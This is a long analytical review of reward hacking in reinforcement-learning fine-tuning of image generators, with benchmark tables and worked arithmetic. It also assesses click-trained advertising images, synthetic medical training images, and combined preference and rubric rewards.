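All four runs also produced malformed objects, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. This helps to explain why combining rewards only partly solved the problem. A second reward can correct the first only where it penalises errors that the first misses. The detector lowers the score of a picture with a missing racket, which HPSv2 might not penalise, but neither reliably penalises a bent one.

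To test this directly, Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one containing an obvious fault. A scorer earned one point for preferring the clean image and half a point for a tie:

| Scorer | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Aesthetic predictor | 42 |
| HPSv2 | 53 |
| ORM | 56 |
| Grounding DINO | 58 |
| UnifiedReward | 65 |
| ImageReward | 68 |
| ArtifactReward | 80 |

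HPSv2 was barely better than guessing, and the aesthetic predictor scored the faulty image higher more than half the time. ORM and the detector gave equal scores to about 70 per cent of the pairs.

ArtifactReward is the researchers' own remedy. They ask a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts, and use the probability of "no" as the score:

$$R=\frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}}+p_{\text{no}}}$$

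A program improves the question put to the model, which needs no further training. The program collects wrong answers, has a language model criticise the wording, and keeps the rewrites that work best. This took only about 200 labelled images. Hong and colleagues don't state that the 202 test pairs were separate from those images, so the 80 per cent figure may overstate how well the detector works.

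They then added ArtifactReward to each of the training runs. GPT-4o rated the realism of the results on a scale from 0 to 1, for versions of Janus-Pro with one billion and seven billion parameters:

| Training reward | 1B alone | 1B with ArtifactReward | 7B alone | 7B with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | – | 0.55 | – |
| HPSv2 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
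| ORM | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| HPSv2 + Grounding DINO | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.65 |

ArtifactReward raised realism in every run. In runs that also used HPSv2, it usually lowered GPT-4o's aesthetic rating, for example from 0.61 to 0.55 for the smaller generator. Hong and colleagues attribute the lower ratings to less exaggerated colour.

The table also gives mixed evidence of hacking. Every reward improved the smaller generator's realism, even without ArtifactReward. HPSv2 clearly harmed only the larger generator, perhaps because a better generator has more room to get worse. Another possibility is that GPT-4o, which judged the images, missed some of the bent rackets. No people rated the results, and an AI judge may well miss the same flaws as an AI artifact detector.

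### When tiny gaps count as large ones

The way training uses the scores may be partly to blame. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned FLUX.1 [dev] with Flow-GRPO, which compares each image only with others for the same prompt. With HPSv2 as the reward, the score kept rising, but the images became severely over-saturated around step 160. With UnifiedReward, a vision-language model that scores images, they drifted more slowly towards an unnaturally dark style.

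Wang and colleagues blame the step that divides by the standard deviation. Suppose four pictures of the mug score 0.710, 0.712, 0.714 and 0.716. The mean is 0.713 and the standard deviation 0.0022, so the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The advantages would be the same if the gaps between the scores were a hundred times wider.

A gap of 0.002 may be random noise, which probably does limited damage because the errors for different prompts point in different directions and mostly cancel. But if HPSv2 always scores slightly more saturated images slightly higher, the most saturated of several otherwise similar images gets an advantage of 1.34 every time, however small its lead. HPSv2's scores varied less within a group than UnifiedReward's, which fits the earlier collapse, although the two models differ in other ways.

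The proposed remedy replaces scores with win rates. A vision-language model compares every pair of images in the group, and each image's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. With eight images per prompt, this takes 28 comparisons, and it raised the scoring time from three to seven seconds per training step.

The arithmetic doesn't support Wang and colleagues' argument that win rates prevent the amplification because they spread out between 0 and 1. If the judge ranks the four mugs in the same order as before, their win rates are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Pref-GRPO then subtracts the mean of 0.5 and divides by the standard deviation of 0.37, which again gives −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34.

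Win rates do limit the influence of a single outlying score. For scores of 0.710, 0.711, 0.712 and 0.730, ordinary normalisation gives the top image an advantage of 1.73, while win rates give it 1.34.

Wang and colleagues also ran an experiment that separates the win rates from the new judge. They measured prompt-following on UniGenBench, their own set of 600 prompts, with Gemini 2.5 Pro checking the images:

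| Training of FLUX.1 [dev] | UniGenBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3 | 62.9 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.6 | 67.3 |
| UnifiedReward scores turned into win rates | 64.3 | 68.1 |
| Pref-GRPO, with a judge that compares pairs | 69.5 | 70.5 |

Most of the improvement over ordinary scores came from the pairwise judge. Converting the old scores into win rates added less than a point on either test, though Wang and colleagues report that it substantially reduced the drift towards dark images.

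Win rates probably don't remove the fault. If a judge consistently prefers the more saturated of two pictures, the most saturated picture in every group still wins most often, so training keeps pushing towards saturation. Wang and colleagues saw no such drift in their training run, and when they reversed 10 per cent of the judge's decisions at random, the UniGenBench score fell only from 69.5 to 67.9. But a consistent bias accumulates instead of mostly cancelling out as random reversals do. They also didn't have people compare the images. The evidence so far is that win rates slow the hacking, at least with this judge. A much longer run, or a judge with a deliberately planted bias, would be a better test of whether they stop it.

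### One glossy style

A generator can also score well by making nearly the same picture every time. In an extreme case, *PRDP* (2024) trained Stable Diffusion with DDPO on the LAION aesthetic predictor, using the names of 45 animals as prompts and no drift penalty, and the generator made similar images for all 45. With preference models, the loss of variety is usually subtler. *DiverseGRPO* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes generators that converge on similar faces and camera angles.

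Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, measured the loss in FLUX.1 [dev] with HPSv2.1 as the reward. They wrote 3,200 prompts that ask for particular faces, art styles, layouts and tones, so a generator could do well only by varying its output on request. To measure style coverage, they matched each generated picture to the most similar painting in a large collection, estimated how much of the collection the generator could reach, and divided by the same figure for real paintings. These are the results, including their own method, D²-Align:

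| Measure | Before training | Flow-GRPO | Flow-GRPO, CLIP added | D²-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of faces (lower is more varied) | 0.280 | 0.391 | 0.276 | 0.251 |
| Style coverage | 0.179 | 0.044 | 0.133 | 0.253 |
| Variety of layout | 0.563 | 0.389 | 0.506 | 0.636 |
| Variety of tone | 0.408 | 0.168 | 0.316 | 0.412 |

Flow-GRPO cut style coverage by three quarters. Adding CLIP to the reward restored much of the variety, but three of the four measures stayed below the untrained generator's. CLIP presumably helped because it lowers the score of a picture that isn't in the requested style.

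Human raters also saw less variety after training. Twenty raters looked at sets of images from five generators and chose the set that best showed the requested variety. For tone, they chose the untrained generator 26.7 per cent of the time and the version trained with Flow-GRPO 7.7 per cent of the time; an even split would have given each generator 20 per cent. The trained generator often failed to produce a "low key" or black-and-white picture even when the prompt asked for one, so users couldn't rely on prompts to get the missing styles.

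D²-Align is meant to correct the score itself. Chen, Hu and colleagues noticed that adding the word "realistic" to a prompt lowered HPSv2.1's score for a glossy image. They therefore learned a general adjustment to the prompt's embedding and trained the generator on the adjusted score. This preserved variety, but the comparison with Flow-GRPO isn't quite fair, because Flow-GRPO raised the HPSv2.1 score from 0.310 to 0.367, while D²-Align reached only 0.343. A generator usually keeps more of its variety when it is trained less far toward a score.

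### How well the other repairs work

The most common fix is a penalty for drifting from the base model, but its strength is hard to set. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) found that a strength of 10 gave good images with Stable Diffusion XL and PickScore, while the older Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at that value and did best at 0.1. Each strength needed a separate run of 32 GPU-hours.

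A stronger penalty also preserves only limited variety. In *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared generators that had all reached a GenEval score of 0.95, measuring the average visual difference among 64 images per prompt. The base model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, scored 0.302 on this measure. With a recent training method called RAM, raising the penalty from 1 to 3 increased variety only from 0.163 to 0.184, and at 4 the generator no longer reached the target GenEval score.

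Passaro and colleagues think the usual penalty falls short because it compares the networks' predictions during denoising, and not the finished images. They add a bonus that depends on the finished images:

$$r_{\text{extra}}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[d(x,x')\big]-\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[d(x,y)\big]$$

Here $d$ measures how much two images differ, $x'$ is another image from the generator being trained, and $y$ is an image from the base model. Suppose half the base model's mugs are vivid and half are muted, and training has raised the vivid share to 90 per cent. If a vivid and a muted mug differ by 1 and two mugs of the same kind differ by 0, a vivid mug scores 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4 and a muted one scores 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4. These scores therefore push the generator to make more muted mugs again.

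This bonus raised variety to 0.200, and a version that only rewards difference reached 0.218, still 28 per cent below the base model. These experiments rewarded GenEval scores and correct lettering, so the figures might differ for a preference model.

Other researchers make the penalty more selective. *GARDO* (2025) applies it only to the images whose scores seem least reliable, judging by disagreement among several reward models, and reports that penalising about 10 per cent of images was enough to prevent hacking. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) varies the penalty during training and reports that this reduced the generator's tendency to draw plain white backgrounds.

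A developer can also make the preference model harder to exploit. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) smooths the model so that tiny changes to an image are less likely to make its score jump. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Arena researchers randomly altered the brightness, contrast and saturation of the images in their preference model's training data and added a separate penalty for hacking they had already seen.

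Early stopping requires no extra resources, but it is hard to know when to stop because the reward can keep rising while the images get worse. With HPSv2 as the reward, Wang and colleagues' run collapsed near step 160, and Hong and colleagues' collapsed soon after step 1,200. A generator can also lose variety well before its images look broken. Passaro and colleagues found that a Flow-GRPO generator that had reached 0.95 on GenEval had already lost about half of its variety.

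Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, set a separate stopping point for each prompt. They observe that the best score achievable without reward hacking varies between prompts, so an image of a plain mug may never reach the score of a mountain sunset. They attribute hacking to methods that minimise a fixed constant minus the reward, which sets one target for all prompts. However, the constant has no effect on the gradient. The problem is that the loss keeps rewarding higher scores after an image has reached the best legitimate score for its prompt.

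Their method uses four scores: CLIP, HPS, and two newer preference models called ICT and HP. Training then goes as follows:

1. Generate 50 images for each prompt before training and score them all.
2. Keep an image unless another is at least as good on every score and better on one. The survivors form what economists call a Pareto frontier.
3. Train the generator to move the scores of new images towards the frontier for their prompt.
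4. Have GPT-4o inspect images at intervals. If it sees early signs of hacking, drop the responsible score and return to an earlier checkpoint.
5. Continue with the remaining scores, and let the frontier rise as the generator improves.

GPT-4o, whose verdicts matched those of human experts on 90.5 per cent of 200 test images, eventually removed CLIP and HPS, leaving ICT and HP. The researchers call these two "strong" because they predicted about 88 per cent of choices on two datasets, compared with 73 per cent for HPS. But ICT and one of the datasets come from the group's own earlier work, so the label is less certain. The last step also removes the fixed ceiling, so the generator could still exploit any faults that ICT and HP share.

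Some of these repairs have faced human raters:

| Repair | Raters | Comparison | Chosen (%) | Even split (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D²-Align | 20 | Five generators | 48.2 | 20 |
| Pareto-guided training | 10 | Untrained generator | 76.3 | 50 |
| Pareto-guided training | 10 | Weighted sum of four scores | 79.6 | 50 |
| Pareto-guided training | 10 | HP alone | 61.3 | 50 |

Pareto-guided training beat training on a weighted sum of four scores about as often as it beat the untrained generator, which suggests that the weighted sum achieved little. Training on HP alone apparently did better. Ba and colleagues mention 300 prompts, but every percentage they published is a multiple of 1/93, so each comparison may have had only 93 votes and a sampling error of about five points.

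*Designing Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a smaller test in which eight people compared images from three generators trained on PickScore, without knowing which generator had made each image. They preferred the paper's own method 51.4 per cent of the time, GRPO-Guard 29.4 per cent and DiffusionNFT 19.2 per cent. GRPO-Guard is a variant of Flow-GRPO designed to limit over-optimization. All these tests come from the developers of the winning method, and none isolates the effect of a drift penalty or early stopping. They do show that the training method can make a large difference to which images people prefer, even when the reward is the same.

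### How to detect hacking when the scores are related

Researchers often check for hacking with a second preference model, which works only if the second model has different faults. Suppose both models overrate saturated colour by the same amount. If training lowers an image's true quality by 0.5 but raises its undeserved bonus for saturation by 1, both scores rise by 0.5, so the second score doesn't reveal the hacking.

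Something like this probably happened in Wang and colleagues' experiment. These are the scores for FLUX.1 [dev] before and after training on HPSv2, which made its images over-saturated:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 22.42 | 22.62 |
| ImageReward | 1.27 | 1.34 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 6.13 | 6.20 |
| GenEval | 62.9 | 59.3 |
| UniGenBench | 61.3 | 58.8 |

Scores rose on the first three measures (PickScore, the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward) but fell on the two tests that check what is in the picture. PickScore and the aesthetic predictor are built on CLIP, like HPSv2, and ImageReward was also trained on people's choices between generated images. Wang and colleagues nevertheless call the three measures independent because the generator didn't train on them.

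ImageReward scores don't always agree with those from HPSv2, HPSv3 and PickScore. *Can We Predict The Human Preference For Text-to-Image Content Prior To Generation* (2026) used a predictor to choose promising starting noise. Images generated from that noise scored higher than ordinary ones on the other three models for at least half of the prompts, but lower on ImageReward for more than half. A gain on three related scores is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

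Preference models trained on the same votes can still have different biases. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned one generator with DiT-Reward and another with HPSv3. GPT-5 rated the first 7.41 on average and the second 7.18, and they suspect that DiT-Reward is better at structure and HPSv3 at following the prompt. A scorer built on a different kind of network is therefore a somewhat better check than one built on a similar network, though it can't correct the voters' own biases.

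Ba and colleagues look at individual images instead of averages. Their joint domination rate is the share of images that beat the untrained generator's on every score, and their joint collapse rate is the share that lose on every score. With their own method, 17.1 per cent of images won on all four scores and 2.4 per cent lost on all four, so about four in five got better on some scores and worse on others, or tied. An average would have hidden this. But a glossy image can still win on every score if all the scores overrate gloss.

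A score that rates one image at a time can't detect a loss of variety, so a generator that makes the same attractive mug 64 times would get full marks. Passaro and colleagues therefore left ImageReward and PickScore out of their main comparison. They also compared methods only at equal reward, so that a method couldn't look safer just because it had trained less.

The most direct way to check whether rising scores reflect better pictures is to have people compare images blind, using prompts that the generator didn't train on. *Z-Reward* (2026) used such a comparison to confirm that its pictures had improved along with its scores. But a rater who sees only one image per prompt can't notice when a generator makes almost identical images for the same prompt. To address this, Chen, Hu and colleagues showed raters sets of images and asked about variety directly.

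## Can human feedback steer generators towards practical goals?

Human feedback has helped developers make advertisements that more people click on, and medical images that make diagnostic software more accurate. There is much less published evidence that it increases sales or speeds up design work.

A practical goal is an outcome beyond scoring pictures, such as a shop owner selling a mug, a designer delivering a poster the client can use, or a program trained on synthetic scans recognising a disease in a real one. A preference score can rise without any of these happening.

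### What people say, do and accept

Most preference models learn from what people say they prefer. These votes are cheap to collect, but a rater who chooses a picture of a mug in a café isn't buying the mug and doesn't know that the real one has a square handle.

Developers can also record whether people click on, download, edit or discard pictures. People do these things for their own reasons, which makes the record more realistic but harder to interpret. A designer may download a picture because it is finished or because it needs editing, and a shopper may click on a picture of a mug because she wants the mug or because the handle looks odd.

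A developer can also ask a qualified person whether an image is fit for use. In a guide to testing image models, OpenAI warns that many attractive images still fail because the text is wrong, the style doesn't suit the brand or an edit has changed another part of the picture. A professional can catch these faults but may be wrong about what customers want, and a picture of a mug with no faults may still be too dull to sell mugs.

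The same measure can be a goal for one person and only a proxy for another. A website that charges advertisers for each click earns money from clicks, while a shop owner who advertises there earns nothing until somebody buys.

### New backgrounds for product photographs

If the shop owner already has a photograph of the mug, the generator only needs to draw a new background, but it may draw an unsuitable one or alter the mug. *An Evaluation Framework for Product Images Background Inpainting based on Human Feedback* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) describes a filter for both faults, built at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company. The researchers collected about 44,000 generated pictures that human reviewers had passed or failed, and used them to train a reward model that compares each picture with the original photograph. A separate program outlines the product in both pictures and measures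 how much its pixels differ.

In a test on about 8,000 pictures, 96.4 per cent of those the filter rejected were bad, but it caught only 40.3 per cent of the bad ones. The first figure is high partly because most of the test pictures were bad, about 84 in every 100 if the published rates are combined. The filter would remove 34 of those 84 and one of the 16 good ones, leaving 65 pictures, of which 50 would be bad. Liang and colleagues suggested using the filter to train a generator, but they tested it only as a filter and did not measure sales.

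Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Pinterest Canvas*, describe a system that goes further. Pinterest, an image-sharing site, uses it to replace the white backgrounds of advertisers' photographs:

1. A vision-language model writes several descriptions of possible backgrounds.
2. A generator that Pinterest fine-tuned for this task draws the backgrounds around the product.
3. A reward model, trained on reviewers' past verdicts, picks the candidate least likely to have a defect.
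4. A program enlarges that candidate and pastes the original product back in.
5. Two trained reviewers inspect the result, and either can reject it.

Pasting the product back is a simple way to keep the mug's square handle and doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. The reward model saves reviewers' time, which is the system's main cost. Choosing between two candidates raised the number of acceptable pictures by 7 per cent, and choosing among eight by 10 per cent. Pinterest kept the human reviewers because vision-language models didn't reliably notice subtle defects.

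In a comparison on 996 products, without the reward model, reviewers found no defect in 47.2 per cent of Pinterest's pictures, compared with 42.5 per cent of those from Google's Nano Banana and 26.2 per cent of those from OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. Pinterest's backgrounds were about as good as Nano Banana's, so its lead came from leaving the product unaltered.

Pinterest then ran a live test with about 16 million views for each version. Pictures with generated backgrounds got 18.0 per cent more clicks per view than the original photographs. The test measured users' actual behaviour rather than a model's prediction of it. But the originals had plain white backgrounds, so the test doesn't show how much the reward model contributed. Backgrounds from an untuned generator might also have got more clicks than plain white ones.

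### Training on clicks

In *Towards Reliable Advertising Image Generation Using Human Feedback* (2024), researchers at the online retailer JD.com used human judgements of whether advertising images were usable, and named click data as the next step. Some of them took that step in *CTR-Driven Advertising Image Generation with Multimodal Large Language Models* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2025). CTR stands for click-through rate, the share of views that lead to a click.

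One reward model takes two advertising images for the same product, along with details such as its title and category, and predicts which image got more clicks per view. It was trained on 1.15 million pairs and chose correctly in 58.6 per cent of 1,528 test pairs. GPT-4o and other general models scored close to 50 per cent, the rate expected from guessing.

The accuracy is low partly because the click records are noisy. Each image in the test set had at least 1,000 views, and the click rates in each pair differed by at least 5 per cent. If 2 per cent of viewers click, 1,000 views produce about 20 clicks, give or take four or five, and a 5 per cent difference is one click. The training set accepted images with as few as 50 views, which at that rate would produce one click on average. Many images must have had more views than the minimum, but some surely won their pairs by chance.

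Chen, Feng and colleagues used this reward model to train a language model to write descriptions of backgrounds. They left the diffusion model unchanged because they found that fine-tuning it altered the pictures much less than changing the description did. For each product, the language model wrote two descriptions, the diffusion model drew both, and the reward model chose one. Direct Preference Optimization then made the language model more likely to write the chosen description.

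This soon produced unsuitable backgrounds. Advertising professionals judged pictures of 1,000 products, and the share whose background suited the product fell from 84.2 to 59.7 per cent over five rounds of training. The researchers suggest that this can happen when a sporty background attracts clicks for running shoes and the model then uses it for cosmetics.

Their remedy adds another comparison, which pairs the winning description with the right product and with a wrong or partly hidden one. Training makes the description more probable for the right product than for the other, so "a steaming café table" should become more likely for a mug than for a shoe. With this addition, 79.8 per cent of backgrounds still suited their products after five rounds.

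A one-week live test covered 44 product categories and more than 10 million views. Pictures from the full method got 7.4 per cent more clicks per view than those from the same language model before click training. Ordinary preference training raised clicks per view by 5.7 per cent, and training with either of two older click predictors raised them by less than 4 per cent. This is the most direct evidence here that feedback training changed what shoppers did, because the comparison was with the same system before that training. But professionals had removed pictures with unsuitable backgrounds before the test, so the 5.7 per cent gain does not reflect the main fault of ordinary training, which was producing such backgrounds. In a separate test with over 60 million views, adding the new pictures raised clicks by 2 per cent. The study did not report purchases.

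### Do clicks reward attention instead of value?

Suppose that of 10,000 shoppers who see an accurate picture of the mug, 200 click and 20 buy. Another 10,000 see a prettier picture with the wrong handle. Of these, 260 click, but many leave when they see the real mug, and only 13 buy. The prettier picture gets 30 per cent more clicks but 35 per cent fewer sales, so a generator trained on clicks would learn to draw the wrong handle.

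*AdSEE* (2023) reports a gain that could be of this kind. The study edited the style of 250 advertising images, all containing faces, and showed the old and new versions to users of a mobile browser for five days. The edited images had a higher click rate every day, although restyling a face doesn't make the advertised product better. Other evidence that the two goals conflict comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Ranking Utility Tuning in the Ad Recommender System* (2025), a Pinterest study of which advertisements to show. A reward that focused on conversions, such as purchases, slightly reduced clicks.

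Defenders of clicks can reply that sales are too rare to learn from. To detect a 5 per cent improvement reliably, a test needs roughly 6,300 clicks or sales in each group. At the rates in the mug example, that takes about 310,000 views for clicks and 3.1 million for sales. Few shops could collect that many views for one mug, let alone for each picture a generator makes in training. Clicks also come from shoppers deciding what to look at, which is closer to buying than a paid rater's vote.

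They can also point to live tests in which more meaningful measures rose along with clicks. *Creative4U* (2025) describes month-long tests on the Chinese shopping site Taobao of a model that chooses among existing advertising images. It raised clicks per view by 2.4 per cent and purchases per click by 0.96 per cent compared with an older selection method. Together these imply about 3.4 per cent more purchases per view. The table compares such gains with Pinterest's, including those from a second Pinterest test that made pictures taller:

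| Live test | Clicks per view | More meaningful measure, per view |
|---|---|---|
| Pinterest, new backgrounds | +18.0% | Clicks lasting 30 seconds: +7.6% |
| Pinterest, taller pictures | +12.5% | Clicks lasting 30 seconds: +6.8% |
| Taobao, model alone | +2.4% | Purchases: about +3.4% |
| Taobao, with the site's usual ranking | +1.3% | Purchases: about +1.7% |

Clicks overstated the benefit on Pinterest, where the share of clicks that lasted 30 seconds fell by about 9 per cent with the new backgrounds. On Taobao they slightly understated it. The objection that clicks can mislead is therefore correct, but more clicks don't have to mean fewer sales. The Taobao model also chose among existing pictures, which were presumably already good enough for sellers to use. A generator can attract clicks with a much wider range of pictures, including ones that show a handle the mug doesn't have.

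A reasonable compromise is to use predicted clicks to decide which pictures to test, and live results to decide which to keep. *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (2026) tried this with written advertisements. Its prediction model was too inaccurate to pick the winner, but the model's top 30 candidates included five of the six that later beat the best human-written advertisement.

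### Images for medical training data

Medical researchers want synthetic images because real ones are scarce and private. These images need to be accurate rather than attractive, because a program trained on a generated cell with the wrong nucleus for its type may learn something false.

In an early example, *Aligning Synthetic Medical Images with Clinical Knowledge using Human Feedback* (Sun, Butte and colleagues, 2023) trained a diffusion model on 2,048 pictures of bone-marrow cells. Some of its output scored well on general measures of realism but showed cells with impossible colours or nuclei. A pathologist checked thousands of generated images against seven criteria, such as cell size and the shape of the nucleus, and marked an image as implausible if it failed any of them. A reward model learned to predict these judgements. It was also trained on real pictures labelled with the wrong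 cell type, so that it learned to penalise even realistic images if they showed the wrong cell. Sun and colleagues report that fine-tuning with this reward made the images more plausible to experts and more useful for training other programs.

Asking a pathologist about every image is slow. In *Doctor Approved*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead had a dermatologist write checklists for 20 skin diseases. Each checklist has five criteria for the marks on the skin, which are their location, type, shape or size, colour and texture. Their generator takes a photograph of one disease and redraws the skin to show another. They used GPT-4o to check two versions of each image against the checklist, and trained the generator on 1,024 such pairs.

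Medical experts then checked 200 images from each method against the same lists. The researchers also added each method's images to 3,100 real photographs, trained a program to name the disease, and tested it on another 3,100 real photographs:

| Synthetic images | Met at least 3 of 5 criteria (%) | Accuracy of diagnosis (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 29.3 |
| From text, no feedback | 2.0 | 25.6 |
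| From photographs, no feedback | 18.5 | 31.5 |
| From photographs, feedback through a reward model | 38.9 | 33.5 |
| From photographs, feedback through preference pairs | 55.5 | 38.3 |

The last column makes this stronger evidence than a preference score. The experts used the same checklists as GPT-4o, so the generator could have learned to satisfy the lists without drawing the diseases properly, but then its images probably wouldn't have helped a program recognise the diseases in real images. The quality of the expert's instructions also mattered, since accuracy reached only 32.8 per cent with a one-sentence description of each disease instead of the detailed checklist.

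The gain is still far from a benefit to patients. All the photographs came from one collection, so the test doesn't show how well the program would work in a new clinic. A better diagnostic program reached 49.9 per cent without synthetic images and 55.0 per cent with the best ones, so choosing that program helped more than improving the images did.

### Tests with design professionals

*Best AI Image Models 2026* (Rebules, 2026) describes a blind test run in August by Everypixel, a company that offers several image generators through its own app. Thirteen production professionals made 863 choices across 48 commercial scenes, comparing real photographs with images from GPT Image 2, Qwen Image 2 and FLUX.2 Klein 9B.

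GPT Image 2 ranked above the photographs overall. But when the professionals compared the two directly for photographic plausibility, they chose the photograph 51.7 per cent of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. Four sources make six possible pairings, so each pairing may have had only about 144 votes and a sampling error of four percentage points.

Rebules concludes that people stop agreeing on which image is better once generators are good enough, but gives no figures for agreement. An earlier study from the same company, Everypixel's *GPT Image 2.0 Production Benchmark* (2026), gives some reason to doubt this. Four professionals rated 34 images on six criteria. An image counted as production-ready if at least three of them rated its practical value 8 or more out of 10. Among the published results, they were unanimous about the three highest-scoring scenes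 and disagreed most visibly about the worst, a crowded Tokyo market. One designer gave it 1 out of 10 on every criterion, while the other three must have averaged almost 9 to produce its overall score of 6.9.

These results can both be right, because professionals may agree that two pictures are usable and still disagree about which is better. Judging by Wu and colleagues' annotators, agreement depends more on the gap in quality between two images than on how good the images are. To test the claim properly, Everypixel would need to have the same people judge pairs of images from old generators and pairs from new ones, and publish the rate of agreement for each group.

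The company also claims that the best generator depends on the task. Its evidence is weak, since only three of the seven generators it recommends were included in the shared blind test. *ImagenWorld*, a benchmark with 20,000 human annotations of 14 models, provides better support. It found that models do worse on screenshots and information graphics than on art and photographs, and that Qwen-Image came closer to the leading closed systems on text-heavy images.

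But one generator can lead overall. In *Beyond Basic Generation*, a benchmark from Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, GPT Image 2 leads by about five points in both Chinese and English. Cost and speed can affect the choice more than quality does. In IMG.LY's *introducing imgly ai benchmarks*, which uses an AI judge, GPT Image 2 rendered all the required text correctly and had the best brand colours. But it came 22nd out of 23 when all eight criteria counted equally, partly because it cost 91 times as much per image as the cheapest model.

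All these studies compare finished products, so they can't show whether training on human feedback made any of them more useful. "Production-ready" is a professional's prediction, and Everypixel didn't report whether a client accepted the pictures or how much work they saved.

### What a convincing test would measure

None of the studies of generated advertising pictures described here reports sales or returns. A better test would randomly show each shopper one of three pictures of the same mug: the original photograph, the photograph with a background from the base model, or the photograph with a background from the fine-tuned model. Comparing the results for the two generated backgrounds would show what the fine-tuning added. The shop should count purchases minus returns, because a customer may send the mug back if its handle doesn't match the picture, and should run the test until the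 new pictures are no longer a novelty. One small shop couldn't collect enough sales, but Pinterest's background test had more than 16 million views in each group.

For designers, researchers could randomly assign real jobs to the base or fine-tuned generator and record how long it takes until the client accepts a picture, including time spent on repairs and discarded drafts. In medicine, they could train a separate diagnostic program on each generator's images and test both programs on patients from clinics that supplied no training photographs. They should report missed diagnoses separately for each disease and skin tone, since an average could hide faulty images of a rare condition.

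## Should preference models replace automated metrics or be combined with them?

The best recent evidence favours combining preference models with automated metrics, provided that the developer does more than add up the scores. In October 2026, the Arena researchers trained the same generator separately with a preference model, an automated checklist, and both. In comparisons by AI models, only the version trained with both was clearly better than the original generator.

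### The case for each option

The argument for replacing automated metrics is that a preference model can learn from anything voters react to, such as the lighting, the angle of an object or an ugly hand in the corner, without anyone having to list these factors in advance. An automated metric checks only what its designers thought of, and older metrics barely beat guessing at predicting which of two images a person would choose. But voters can overlook missing details. If a prompt asks for eleven things and the prettier of two images leaves one out, many people will still choose it. A model trained on their votes then learns that good looks can make up for an omission.

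Automated metrics alone make sense when a program can check whether an image meets the goal. A shop that needs a picture with exactly one mug and a correctly spelled slogan gains little from a model of other people's preferences. But a dull or ugly picture with the right contents gets a perfect score, so training on these metrics alone does nothing to preserve qualities they don't measure.

Combining the two should help if each penalises faults that the other misses. This isn't guaranteed, since Hong and colleagues got images of bent tennis rackets whether they optimised the generator for a preference score, an object detector's score or both. Adding the scores together also lets a gain in one offset a loss in the other. In an unweighted sum, a picture that loses one point for a missing object but gains two for prettier light ends up with a higher total.

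### What the Arena researchers rewarded

*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* uses a four-part reward that includes a preference model built on Qwen3.6-27B, a vision-language model with 27 billion parameters. The preference model draws on about five million votes that Arena visitors cast between April 2025 and June 2026 on images from more than 100 generators.

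The next part is a rubric reward for requested content. Before training, Gemini 3 Pro turned each of 10,000 prompts from Arena users into a checklist of yes-or-no questions. Some questions depend on others, so if the image has no mug, "Is the mug blue?" isn't asked and counts as a "no". During training, a vision-language judge (the ordinary Qwen3.6-27B) answers the questions for each image, and the reward is the share of "yes" answers.

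This content checklist has a loophole because a generator can get more "yes" answers by making every item unmistakable. One prompt was for children's toys that appear only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a forgotten cup of tea. A generator trained on both the preference model and the checklist also drew a solid wooden horse on the table.

The researchers therefore added a constraint checklist for unwanted content. Its questions include whether the background is plain and whether the picture is free of prominent objects that aren't in the prompt. A "yes" always means that the image complies.

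Many prompts leave room for invention, though. A woman or some flowers beside the road would be a reasonable addition to a country road in an Impressionist style. A Gemini model therefore labelled every prompt strict, neutral or open, and the constraint checklist affects the reward only for strict prompts, which make up about three in ten. "Cat in red moccasins" is open, while a request for a pixel-art spaceship "with no background" is strict. The shop owner's "a blue mug on a plain background" would presumably be strict too, so the steam and the rainy window would lower the café scene's reward. Two of the researchers labelled 400 prompts and agreed with the model 89.5 per cent of the time on whether a prompt was strict.

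The last part deals with reward hacking. After a first training run, the researchers reviewed 205 failures and found two recurring faults: garbled lettering that nobody had asked for, and a photographic look in pictures that should have been drawings. They built a detector for each. The lettering detector needs only the finished image. The photographic-look detector compares the image with the base model's picture for the same prompt, and runs only if the prompt asks for a style other than photography.

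When a detector finds a fault in an image, it cancels any positive reward from the preference model. An image that passes gets no bonus, because a bonus would give the generator another score to exploit.

### The formula and a worked image

The three scores have different scales, so the program first subtracts each score's average over the current batch of images and divides by its standard deviation. With $z$ for the results, the reward is

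$$R=\big(z_{\text{pref}}-v\,\max(z_{\text{pref}},0)\big)+z_{\text{content}}+g\,z_{\text{constraint}}$$

where $v$ is 1 if a detector has found a fault and 0 otherwise, and $g$ is 1 for a strict prompt and 0 otherwise. The three parts have equal weight, which the researchers did not tune. DiffusionNFT then uses the reward to train the generator.

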